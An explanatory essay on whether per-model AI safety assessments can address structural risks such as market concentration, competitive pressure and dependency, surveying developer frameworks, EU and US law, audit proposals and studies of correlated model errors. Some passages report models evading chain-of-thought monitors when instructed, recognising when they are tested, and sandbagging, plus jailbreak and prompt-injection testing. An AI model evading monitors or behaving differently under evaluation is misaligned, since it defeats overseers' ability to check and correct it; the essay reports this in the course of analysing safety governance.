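# Can safety assessments of individual AI deployments address systemic risks such as market concentration?

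## What is an individual AI safety assessment, and what makes a risk structural?

An AI safety assessment examines whether an AI system could cause serious harm and whether the precautions around it are good enough. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, assess them before each major release and publish the results in a document called a system card. Government institutes and private testing firms do part of the work. Most of these assessments are individual, meaning that assessors judge one model, or one deployment of it, by its own capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.

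A deployment means making a model available for use, and one model can have several. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two deployments of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. So a judgement that a release is safe covers the model together with its safeguards and expected users.

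Some of the harms people expect from AI do not start with any one model. For example, a few firms may end up with most of a market, or developers may cut corners because their rivals do. Whether individual assessments can address such harms depends partly on how the assessments work and partly on the kind of risk.

### How developers assess a frontier model

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure Google DeepMind uses against deliberate misuse. Assessors start with a threat model, which is a concrete account of how someone could do severe harm with the system, who that person might be, which capabilities they would need and how much damage would follow. They then use the threat model to build capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. A test of cyberattack capability, for example,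 might require the model to find and exploit a software flaw. The developer also sets a threshold and ties it to a score on the tasks. If the model scores below that threshold, the developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm and needs no special protection.

If the model scores above the threshold, the developer adds protections. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors use, limits access to vetted users and guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. The developer then red-teams the system, with testers playing the attacker. A real attacker may try much harder than the testers, so the red team gets advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defences. The last step is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this step.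 Red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but how that difficulty translates into overall risk needs more research.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because it crossed a safety threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Critical means that Astra, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with little human direction along the way.

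OpenAI also tested how the model behaves and how well its protections hold. For ordinary harmful requests, it built a deliberately difficult set of conversations from real usage and counted how often Astra's responses stayed within policy with the outer layers of protection switched off. For jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse), it used a fixed set of attacks, half of them from an attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training. It also ran attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation. Each attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and Astra passes only if every attempt fails. This standard is demanding because even if each attempt had only an independent one per cent chance of success, a model facing a hundred attempts would pass only about 37 per cent of the time.

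Other tests examined Astra as an agent, a system that takes actions with software tools. The success rate of its defence against malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. This is a worse result for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading that text. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

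OpenAI decided to release the model with conditions. It strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. Before the launch, OpenAI had said that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders later. Because of the finding, staff also paused internal work with Astra that did not comply with the new safeguards, and versions of the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

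OpenAI kept updating its card after release. According to the change log, on 22 September the company corrected Astra's health-benchmark scores after finding a misconfiguration, and added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added a second appendix, on a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Each change concerned particular models or a product built on one.

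A threshold can also inform a release decision when a model does not cross it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but lacked "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. It cited persistent weaknesses that keep the model from replacing scarce human experts, and released it with the biological safeguards it already used on other models.

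It is debatable how much to rely on such judgements. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's CB-2 decision on a later model but complained that the company gathers data and then decides by feel, without saying what score would have crossed the threshold. Assessors also disagree. The same blogger's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's own high-level biology tests showed a slight decline for its next flagship, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. Models also increasingly produce text suggesting that they recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic therefore considers their behaviour in real use harder to predict.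 Three outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release, which helps with independence but does not remove this problem.

These are weaknesses in measuring a danger that does lie in the model. The procedure still makes sense, because there is a system to examine and a company that can withhold, restrict or guard it.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

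For years analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it to cause harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division directs attention to the last step in the chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, and leads people to overlook earlier causes and the chances to act on them. They proposed a third, structural perspective, which covers how a technology shapes the situation and incentives of the people around it, and how those incentives shape the technology.

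Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped bring about a war that many of them saw as defensive. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as they note, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that the railways were one.

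People worried about misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or access, while people worried about accidents want a more careful or competent engineer. Both assume that changing one agent would make harm much less likely. The structural view starts from situations in which such a change would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set the snow moving.

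The 2019 essay traces the influence in two directions, one of which is that AI can change the structure. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, so that large companies gain more from it than small ones, markets may become monopolistic even though every system works properly and nobody intends harm. This conclusion depends heavily on whether AI does bring such returns, and the essay presents the mechanism as a possibility that other researchers had raised.

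The structure can also affect AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a real example. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A purely technical review would have found the disabled brake, but the reasons for disabling it lay in the company and the market.

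### What the Google DeepMind definition settles

Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, turned this perspective into one of four categories of risk. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, with "knowingly" understood broadly. In mistakes, the system causes harm without knowing, in the same broad sense, that it will. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where simply changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

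The paper then excludes structural risks from its scope because each tends to need its own remedy, often new norms or institutions that an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. Shah and colleagues still expect their technical work to help somewhat, since a regulator could make more use of models that developers know how to align to a chosen target.

An individual assessment leads, at best, to a change in one system's alignment, a change in its controls, or a different decision by its developer. Taken literally, the definition of structural risks covers only those that no such change would have prevented. Individual assessments therefore cannot prevent structural harms, but this follows from the definition and is not a finding about AI markets or AI companies. Which actual risks fit the definition remains an open question.

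The Uber crash shows how hard that can be to decide. If the engineers had left the brake enabled, that person would probably have lived. By the 2025 definition the crash was therefore not structural, although it is the leading example in the essay that introduced the idea. But suppose the harm is fatal crashes of self-driving cars in general. Different engineers under the same pressure might have made the same choice, at Uber or at a rival, so changing one team would have done much less to prevent such crashes. The answer depends on whether one asks about a single event or a kind of event. Assessments of deployments mostly aim at single events and their direct causes, so they look effective only when the harm is described narrowly.

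A second ambiguity is how much one developer can reduce a risk before it stops being structural. Suppose five developers all plan to release comparable models. If the harm occurs once any three release, one developer's withdrawal has no effect. If the harm instead grows in proportion to the number of models on the market, one withdrawal removes a fifth of it. Both cases count as structural for Shah and colleagues, because neither withdrawal prevents the harm. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording, which requires the level of risk to stay basically unchanged, only the first clearly qualifies. An assessment that could cut a harm by a fifth is well worth having, and a definition based on prevention hides its value.

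### Mixed causes and the question of blame

A more basic objection is that the categories do not match how things go wrong. In the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a colleague argue that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, which can also have structural causes. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk. Her co-author went further in a later comment, saying that failures often result from a complicated mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives. Sorting risks by which cause is "mostly" responsible adds confusion, because nobody has said what "mostly" means.

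The objection has merit, and Shah and colleagues concede much of it when they write that their four areas overlap and that many concrete scenarios will combine several. It is a weaker objection to the counterfactual question, because we can still ask how much of the risk in a mixed case would remain if one developer behaved as well as possible.

The dispute is partly about blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Krueger (2023) objected that the word "accident" absolves developers who should have known better. He added in the comments that a known side effect is not an accident. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that he reads the words the opposite way. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, he argued, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular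 person or organisation was at fault. Krueger acknowledged the point but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives will push them to be less careful.

Both worries are reasonable, because who is at fault for a harm is a separate question from what would prevent it. The 2025 paper conflates the two when one of its figures describes structural risks as dynamics in which no single agent is at fault. Every firm in an industry may behave recklessly even though no single firm's reform would avert the harm. Competitive pressure doesn't remove individual fault either. A commenter under Whittlestone's post pointed to the scale that lawyers use, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Engineers who switch off a brake knowing that someone may die as a result are reckless on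 that scale, however hard their employer and its rivals press them. Calling a risk structural is a claim about what would reduce it, and people can still be at fault for it.

### Three risks and three tests

Three AI risks probably count as structural. Market concentration means that a few firms come to hold most of a market, and with it much of the power over how people use AI. Competitive pressure is the incentive to spend less time or care on safety because rivals may gain from any delay. Dependency is reliance on a supplier that customers cannot replace quickly or cheaply, for example when many hospitals or banks build their work around the same company's model.

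Writers often call such risks "systemic", a word with three uses. In finance, it means the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread until the whole system stops working and the wider economy suffers. In the European Union's AI Act, it means the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a single model can carry a systemic risk. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence written for governments, uses the word for broad effects of widespread AI use on society, such as those on jobs.

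A label such as "structural" is little help in deciding whether an individual assessment can address a risk, so it is better to ask the same three questions about each risk. Can assessors detect it by examining only this model or deployment? Can they attribute a share of it to this deployment, by comparing what happens with what would happen if everything else went ahead without it? Would a decision to release, delay, restrict or withdraw this deployment change the outcome enough to matter?

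Astra's cyber capability largely meets these tests. OpenAI detected it by testing the model. Attribution is harder because it requires estimating marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to what attackers could already do with existing models and tools, but a comparison with earlier models gives a start. OpenAI could also change the outcome by restricting access, although how much this helps depends on other companies, since a rival that released an equally capable model without restrictions would undo part of the benefit.

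The answers can differ for the same risk. An inspector who examined the Uber car in 2018 could have detected the disabled brake, attributed the danger to that vehicle and ended it by having the brake switched on. The pressure on the engineers would have remained. When assessors can see a risk but no decision about a single deployment would reduce it, more testing of the same kind will not help. The remedy has to come from someone with authority over several developers.

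## Which systemic risks do today's assessments and laws cover?

Assessors mostly examine the dangers that a company's policy or a law requires them to. Most of these policies and laws focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. They rarely mention market concentration or dependence on a supplier. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to including these risks, but it lets developers decide whether they matter for a particular model.

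The stated reasons for this narrow scope vary, and a reason that works for a company may not work for a legislature.

### Company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a capability a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure capabilities that closely track the potential for it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

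Market concentration would probably not qualify. The economic damage might be large enough, but no test of a model's abilities can show how much of the market its developer will hold in five years, because that depends on prices, contracts, rivals and regulators. Monopolies also existed long before 2021, and governments can break them up, although one too powerful to regulate might count as irremediable. Dependency comes a little closer to qualifying. If thousands of hospitals relied on one model and it failed, the harm would be immediate. But a model's test scores don't show how many hospitals use it or how quickly they could switch to another.

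OpenAI also keeps a list of "Research Categories" for capabilities that do not yet meet its conditions. These include sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. The list lets OpenAI include dangers that it cannot yet measure well, but these too are abilities of a single model, and the list does not cover dangers that lie outside the model.

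AI self-improvement is the tracked category closest to market concentration. A model at the Critical level could fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. The first company to have such a model might pull far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's stated concern is instead that new capabilities and risks would emerge faster than its oversight could handle, but its evaluation could still give early evidence about concentration.

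In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It covers four "systemic" risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

A legal requirement can bring a risk into a company's framework before anyone has a good test for it, as happened with harmful manipulation at OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company would handle persuasion outside that framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. But the EU's Code requires companies that sign it to assess harmful manipulation, and the 2026 framework,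 which OpenAI wrote partly to comply with the Code, includes it. OpenAI has set no risk tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

These documents may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework to classify GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards throughout a model's life, from sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research to monitoring in internal use and protection against misuse after release. These safeguards cover more stages but still address one model at a time.

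Anthropic's assessments also start from what its models can do. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) examines at length how misaligned models could cause harm in high-stakes settings, and updates the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. In April, Anthropic strengthened outside checks on these reports by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request external reviews. Outside reviewers make the findings more credible, but they do not by themselves add market concentration to the subjects reviewed.

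Anthropic has started to consider problems beyond the release of a single model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company said in its October roadmap that policies against dangerous deployments may also need to address the pace of AI development. That pace involves the whole industry, so this is a step towards addressing structural risk, though it does not cover market share.

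Google DeepMind has been the most explicit about what it leaves out. Shah and colleagues excluded structural risks, which they considered a matter for new norms and institutions. They did call for broad agreement on safety standards, so that competitive pressure would not start a race to the bottom. But their strategy against misuse relies on the company's Frontier Safety Framework, whose September 2025 version set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and included an initial approach to misalignment.

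System cards report the results of tests for problems such as jailbreaks and misaligned behaviour. Astra could do well on OpenAI's tests for these problems no matter how many hospitals relied on it.

### Proposals for outside audits

Outside auditors could in principle look further than a developer does. The Russian-language article *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026) summarises the principles for such audits that OpenAI published in September 2026. Auditors would examine the company's safety cases, its main safeguards, its tests for misalignment and for the dangers in the Preparedness Framework, and serious incidents such as the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. They could take longer than pre-release testers, because their work would not depend on a launch date. But OpenAI and the auditors would agree the scope in advance, and much of the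 work would be checking the company's own safety claims, which would not cover dependency unless OpenAI made a claim about it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the more ambitious proposal that auditors assess the whole company, because a correct verdict on one model can give a false picture of its developer. An audit might clear the flagship product and miss a riskier internal model with wider permissions. Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe when combined. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still contribute to harm when software links many of its actions together.

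This would correct some of the weaknesses of individual assessment, but Brundage and colleagues still limit the audit to risks where a company's action or inaction can be "directly linked to harmful outcomes". They name four: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI or emotional dependence on it. Structural risks are "not a design target" of the list. It leaves out, for example, the gradual loss of human skills, economic transformation in general, and a society that becomes more vulnerable to power cuts because it uses AI everywhere. They say that they do not oppose audits of such risks, and that transparency rules for companies could help to show how to address them.

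Emotional dependence is included even though it develops slowly, involves many people's choices and has no single moment of failure. Auditors can still connect it to how a company designs and sells its product. A hospital's dependence on an AI supplier has a similar mix of causes. The supplier affects it through its contracts and how easily customers can switch suppliers, while the hospital decides whether to keep a backup. The requirement of a direct link to a company excludes harms that no company's conduct explains, but some causes of dependency could therefore meet it.

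Brundage and colleagues tested their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The four categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI and those that did little damage. This is good evidence that the list covers the kinds of harm people report as incidents, but weak evidence about structural risks, because markets become concentrated gradually and people don't report that as an incident.

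Auditors might still help detect such risks as a side effect of their work. Brundage and colleagues note that a firm that audits several developers can compare them and notice patterns that are hard to see from inside one company. For example, it might discover that three developers rely on the same safety filter. For this to be useful, confidentiality rules would have to let the auditor report the combined finding.

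### How EU law defines systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) therefore determines which risks they must assess.

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Article 3(64)). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes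 the companies and users who build on a model or use products that contain it.

Dependency easily satisfies the parts of the definition about reach and spread. If one model supports thousands of products, a fault in it can affect all of them. The opening requirement, that the risk be specific to frontier capabilities, is harder to meet. Suppose hospitals use a model to summarise patient notes, a task that many cheaper models can do. An outage would be just as disruptive with an ordinary model, so the risk isn't specific to frontier capabilities. But if hospitals rely on the model for diagnoses that no other model can make, they may have no alternative because it is so capable. A lawyer could argue that this dependency meets the definition.

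It is similarly unclear whether market concentration results from a model's high-impact capabilities. A company may gain market share because its model is better than every other, or because it already sells customers their office software and adds the model to the package. Only the first explanation connects the risk to high-impact capabilities. Both may be true, and testing the model will not show how much each contributed.

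The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act. Its chairs and vice-chairs favor a narrow reading of the Act's systemic-risk duties, and write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have them. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the drafters worried that hundreds of models would soon exceed this threshold. They therefore urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That would keep the rules focused on the most dangerous models but make it harder to cover dependency on popular models with unexceptional capabilities.

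Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can use these powers only on a particular company over that company's own models, so it cannot use them to limit how many banks depend on the same supplier.

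### What the Code of Practice requires

Companies that sign the chapter agree to assess four risks for every model it covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Each one lists candidates, studies their nature and causes, and decides which of them its model poses. The European Commission's chapter gives examples that signatories should draw on for the list, including economic security, "concentration of power", privacy, the environment and non-human welfare. A signatory therefore has to consider concentration of power but may conclude that its model poses no such systemic risk, which it cannot do for cyberattacks.

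Concentration of power is broader than market concentration. It could mean that one company dominates the sale of AI, or that a political leader uses AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. An assessor could examine the danger from political leaders without considering market shares.

If a signatory decided to assess dependency, the Code would provide much of what it needs. The Code lists the number of business users and end-users, and interactions with other AI systems, among possible sources of risk. It also counts a risk's tendency to grow with a model's reach, or to set off chain reactions, as a reason to treat that risk as systemic. Signatories also gather information from outside the model, for example through market analyses, and should consider adoption trends. A developer could begin without a new kind of laboratory test, by checking its customer records and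 asking its largest customers how long they could operate without the model.

Deciding what level of dependency is acceptable would be harder. For the four compulsory risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, so a developer could base the limit on customers' ability to switch providers. But the developer chooses and justifies the criteria, and a company that earns more from each additional hospital has a reason to set the limit high.

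The Code's remedies work better against dependency than against concentration. If a systemic risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. For example, a developer could reduce the danger from an outage by limiting use in intensive care until hospitals have a backup. But withdrawing a model can increase concentration. Suppose five developers each hold a fifth of the market, and one withdraws because it decides the market is too concentrated. If its customers divide evenly among the other four, each will then hold a quarter.

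### US state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It concerns "catastrophic risk", the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

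The California law's single-incident rule excludes most harm from market concentration. If a dominant supplier overcharges 10,000 businesses by $200,000 each, they lose $2 billion in total, but there is no single incident or damaged property. Dependence on a widely used model comes closer to qualifying, because an outage would be a single incident and could cost more than $1 billion. But an ordinary outage involves no weapon, crime or escape from control, so the law would not count it as a catastrophic risk.

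New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

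Brundage and colleagues compare the coverage of these laws with their own four risk categories, treating California and New York together. They judge that the two state laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out emergent social phenomena, while the EU's Code fully covers the first three and partly covers the fourth. A law could fully cover all four categories and still ignore market concentration, because structural risks are not one of them.

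### The International AI Safety Reports

The International AI Safety Report can cover a broader range of risks because it does not have to determine whether a company may release a model. The 2025 edition listed market concentration and single points of failure among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. It warned that if critical sectors such as finance and healthcare came to rely on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model could cause failures in many places at once.

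In the 2026 edition, the section on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy, while single points of failure appear in the chapter on risk management. A government using the systemic-risk headings as a checklist would therefore find market concentration in the first edition but not the second. Neither edition places any duty on developers.

### Is the narrow scope justified?

There are good reasons to keep an assessment's list of dangers short. An assessment should lead to a decision, so it makes sense to focus on dangers that assessors can detect, attribute and reduce, as they largely can with cyberattack capabilities. A developer's main decision is whether to release its model, and that may have little effect on market concentration or even make it worse, as with the five developers. A longer list would also take staff and attention away from dangers that could kill many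 people. And companies would be judging their own market power, which they have a strong incentive to play down.

These are strong reasons not to make concentration a condition of release, but weaker reasons not to collect evidence about it. A developer often knows better than anyone how many banks or hospitals use its model. It could report those figures without judging whether they are acceptable, and a regulator could combine them with other developers' figures. Incomplete figures would be better than none, though they would miss some customers who use a model through another company's software. OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation shows that a company can include a risk in its framework while its methods for assessing it are still immature.

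Developers can reasonably leave out risks that require new institutions, because they cannot create those institutions. Legislators can create them, so this argument is weaker when applied to laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators who borrow a list of dangers from companies need their own reason for leaving out structural risks.

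AI safety assessments may omit some systemic risks because other laws already cover them. Competition authorities investigate market power, and the EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms assess some of their effects on society. Dependency on a single supplier seems less well covered. A competition authority may ask whether a supplier abuses its position or whether a merger would harm customers, but it has less reason to ask how many hospitals would stop working at once if the supplier's model failed. A supplier can win all of those hospitals' business fairly, with a model that passes every safety test, and still leave them exposed to the same failure.

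## Can every model improve while the whole gets worse?

Suppose three companies use models to screen job applicants, and the same ten good candidates apply to all of them. Each company's model wrongly rejects two of the ten, an error rate of 20 per cent. If all three models reject the same two people, those two get no offer. If each model rejects a different pair, six people get one rejection each and nobody is rejected by all three. An assessor who examined the models one at a time would report a 20 per cent error rate in both cases.

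The example, from Toups, Bommasani and colleagues' *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), shows that an error rate doesn't measure whether people can turn to another model when one fails them, which they care about. A small change to the example shows how every model can improve while the whole gets worse. Three models that each err independently on 30 per cent of cases will all fail together on 2.7 per cent. Suppose each model's error rate falls to 10 per cent, but all three make the same errors. They then fail together on 10 per cent of cases, nearly four times as many. The average user is much better off, but more people have no model that works for them.

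Whether this happens in practice depends on how much real models' errors overlap.

### Errors that one model's score cannot show

Toups and colleagues measured the overlap with a table they call a failure matrix. Each row is a person or an input, such as a photograph, and each column is a model. A cell contains 1 if the model got that input wrong and 0 if it got it right. The average of a column is the model's error rate, the figure found in an individual assessment. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure, an input that every available model gets wrong.

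Some systemic failures will happen by chance, especially if the models are poor. The study therefore compared the observed rate of systemic failure with the rate expected if the models erred independently, which is the product of their error rates. For the three companies in the example, this baseline is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

The data came from an earlier audit of nine systems sold by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three of the systems recognised emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The auditors ran them on eleven datasets in each year from 2020 to 2022. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, the three systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 per cent of the commands, but they all failed on 12.9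 per cent. Systemic failures exceeded the rate expected from independent errors on all eleven datasets.

Toups and colleagues then looked at every case in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point within a year. Of the errors the improving system could have fixed, 27 per cent were on inputs that the other two systems also got wrong, but only about 10 per cent of the errors it did fix were on those inputs. Most of its fixes were on inputs that at least one rival already got right.

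The most striking case is Amazon's text system, whose error rate on a dataset of 12,000 items fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, a gain of 303 correct answers. The number of systemic failures did not change, because the system fixed 78 items that both rivals got wrong but made new errors on 78 others that both got wrong. These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its introduction gives the impression that Amazon's system fixed no such items. An assessor who compared only Amazon's scores for the two years would have seen the improvement but not the unchanged number of systemic failures.

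These results show that systemic failures persist as models improve, not that they become more common. Part of the overlap may arise because some inputs are hard for every model. Systemic failures were more common on faces whose emotion human labellers disagreed about, but they also occurred on faces that nearly all the labellers read the same way. For difficulty alone to explain the pattern, about a quarter of the inputs would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme. They suspected that shared training data and methods also played a part, but the companies disclosed too little for them to check. Adding a differently built model might help if three existing models share a blind spot, but no added model will help if a recording is too noisy to understand.

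People share errors too. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results overlapped more than those of two AI models did. But the models' rate of systemic failure was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two models and two doctors are a very small sample, but the result suggests that replacing doctors with models could reduce shared errors overall while concentrating the remaining ones on one group of patients.

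### Language models make many of the same mistakes

The systems in that audit were built for narrow tasks, and the audit ended in 2022. The largest measurement for language models is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which uses more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

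Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

Better models do not necessarily fail together more often in total, because they also make fewer errors. Their remaining errors may be on the trickiest questions. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may give the same nearly correct answer. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because the best models would all be marked wrong for giving the right answer.

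*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that deals with part of this problem. For each question, it estimates how often wrong answers coincide among all the models except the two being compared. If all the models tend to choose the same wrong option, the baseline for that question goes up, and two models that both choose it no longer look unusually similar. This is a better test of whether two particular models are alike, but the reason all the models gave the same wrong answer makes no difference to a user who needs the right one.

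Models can share many errors even if they rarely all fail on the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. However, a user would not know which model to believe. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors, though a vote that counts weak models equally with strong ones would probably lose some accuracy anyway.

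Shared errors can also distort individual assessments. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks an answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It especially overrates models from its own company. A developer that grades its new model with an older one may therefore miss the faults the two share.

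### Rejection by every employer

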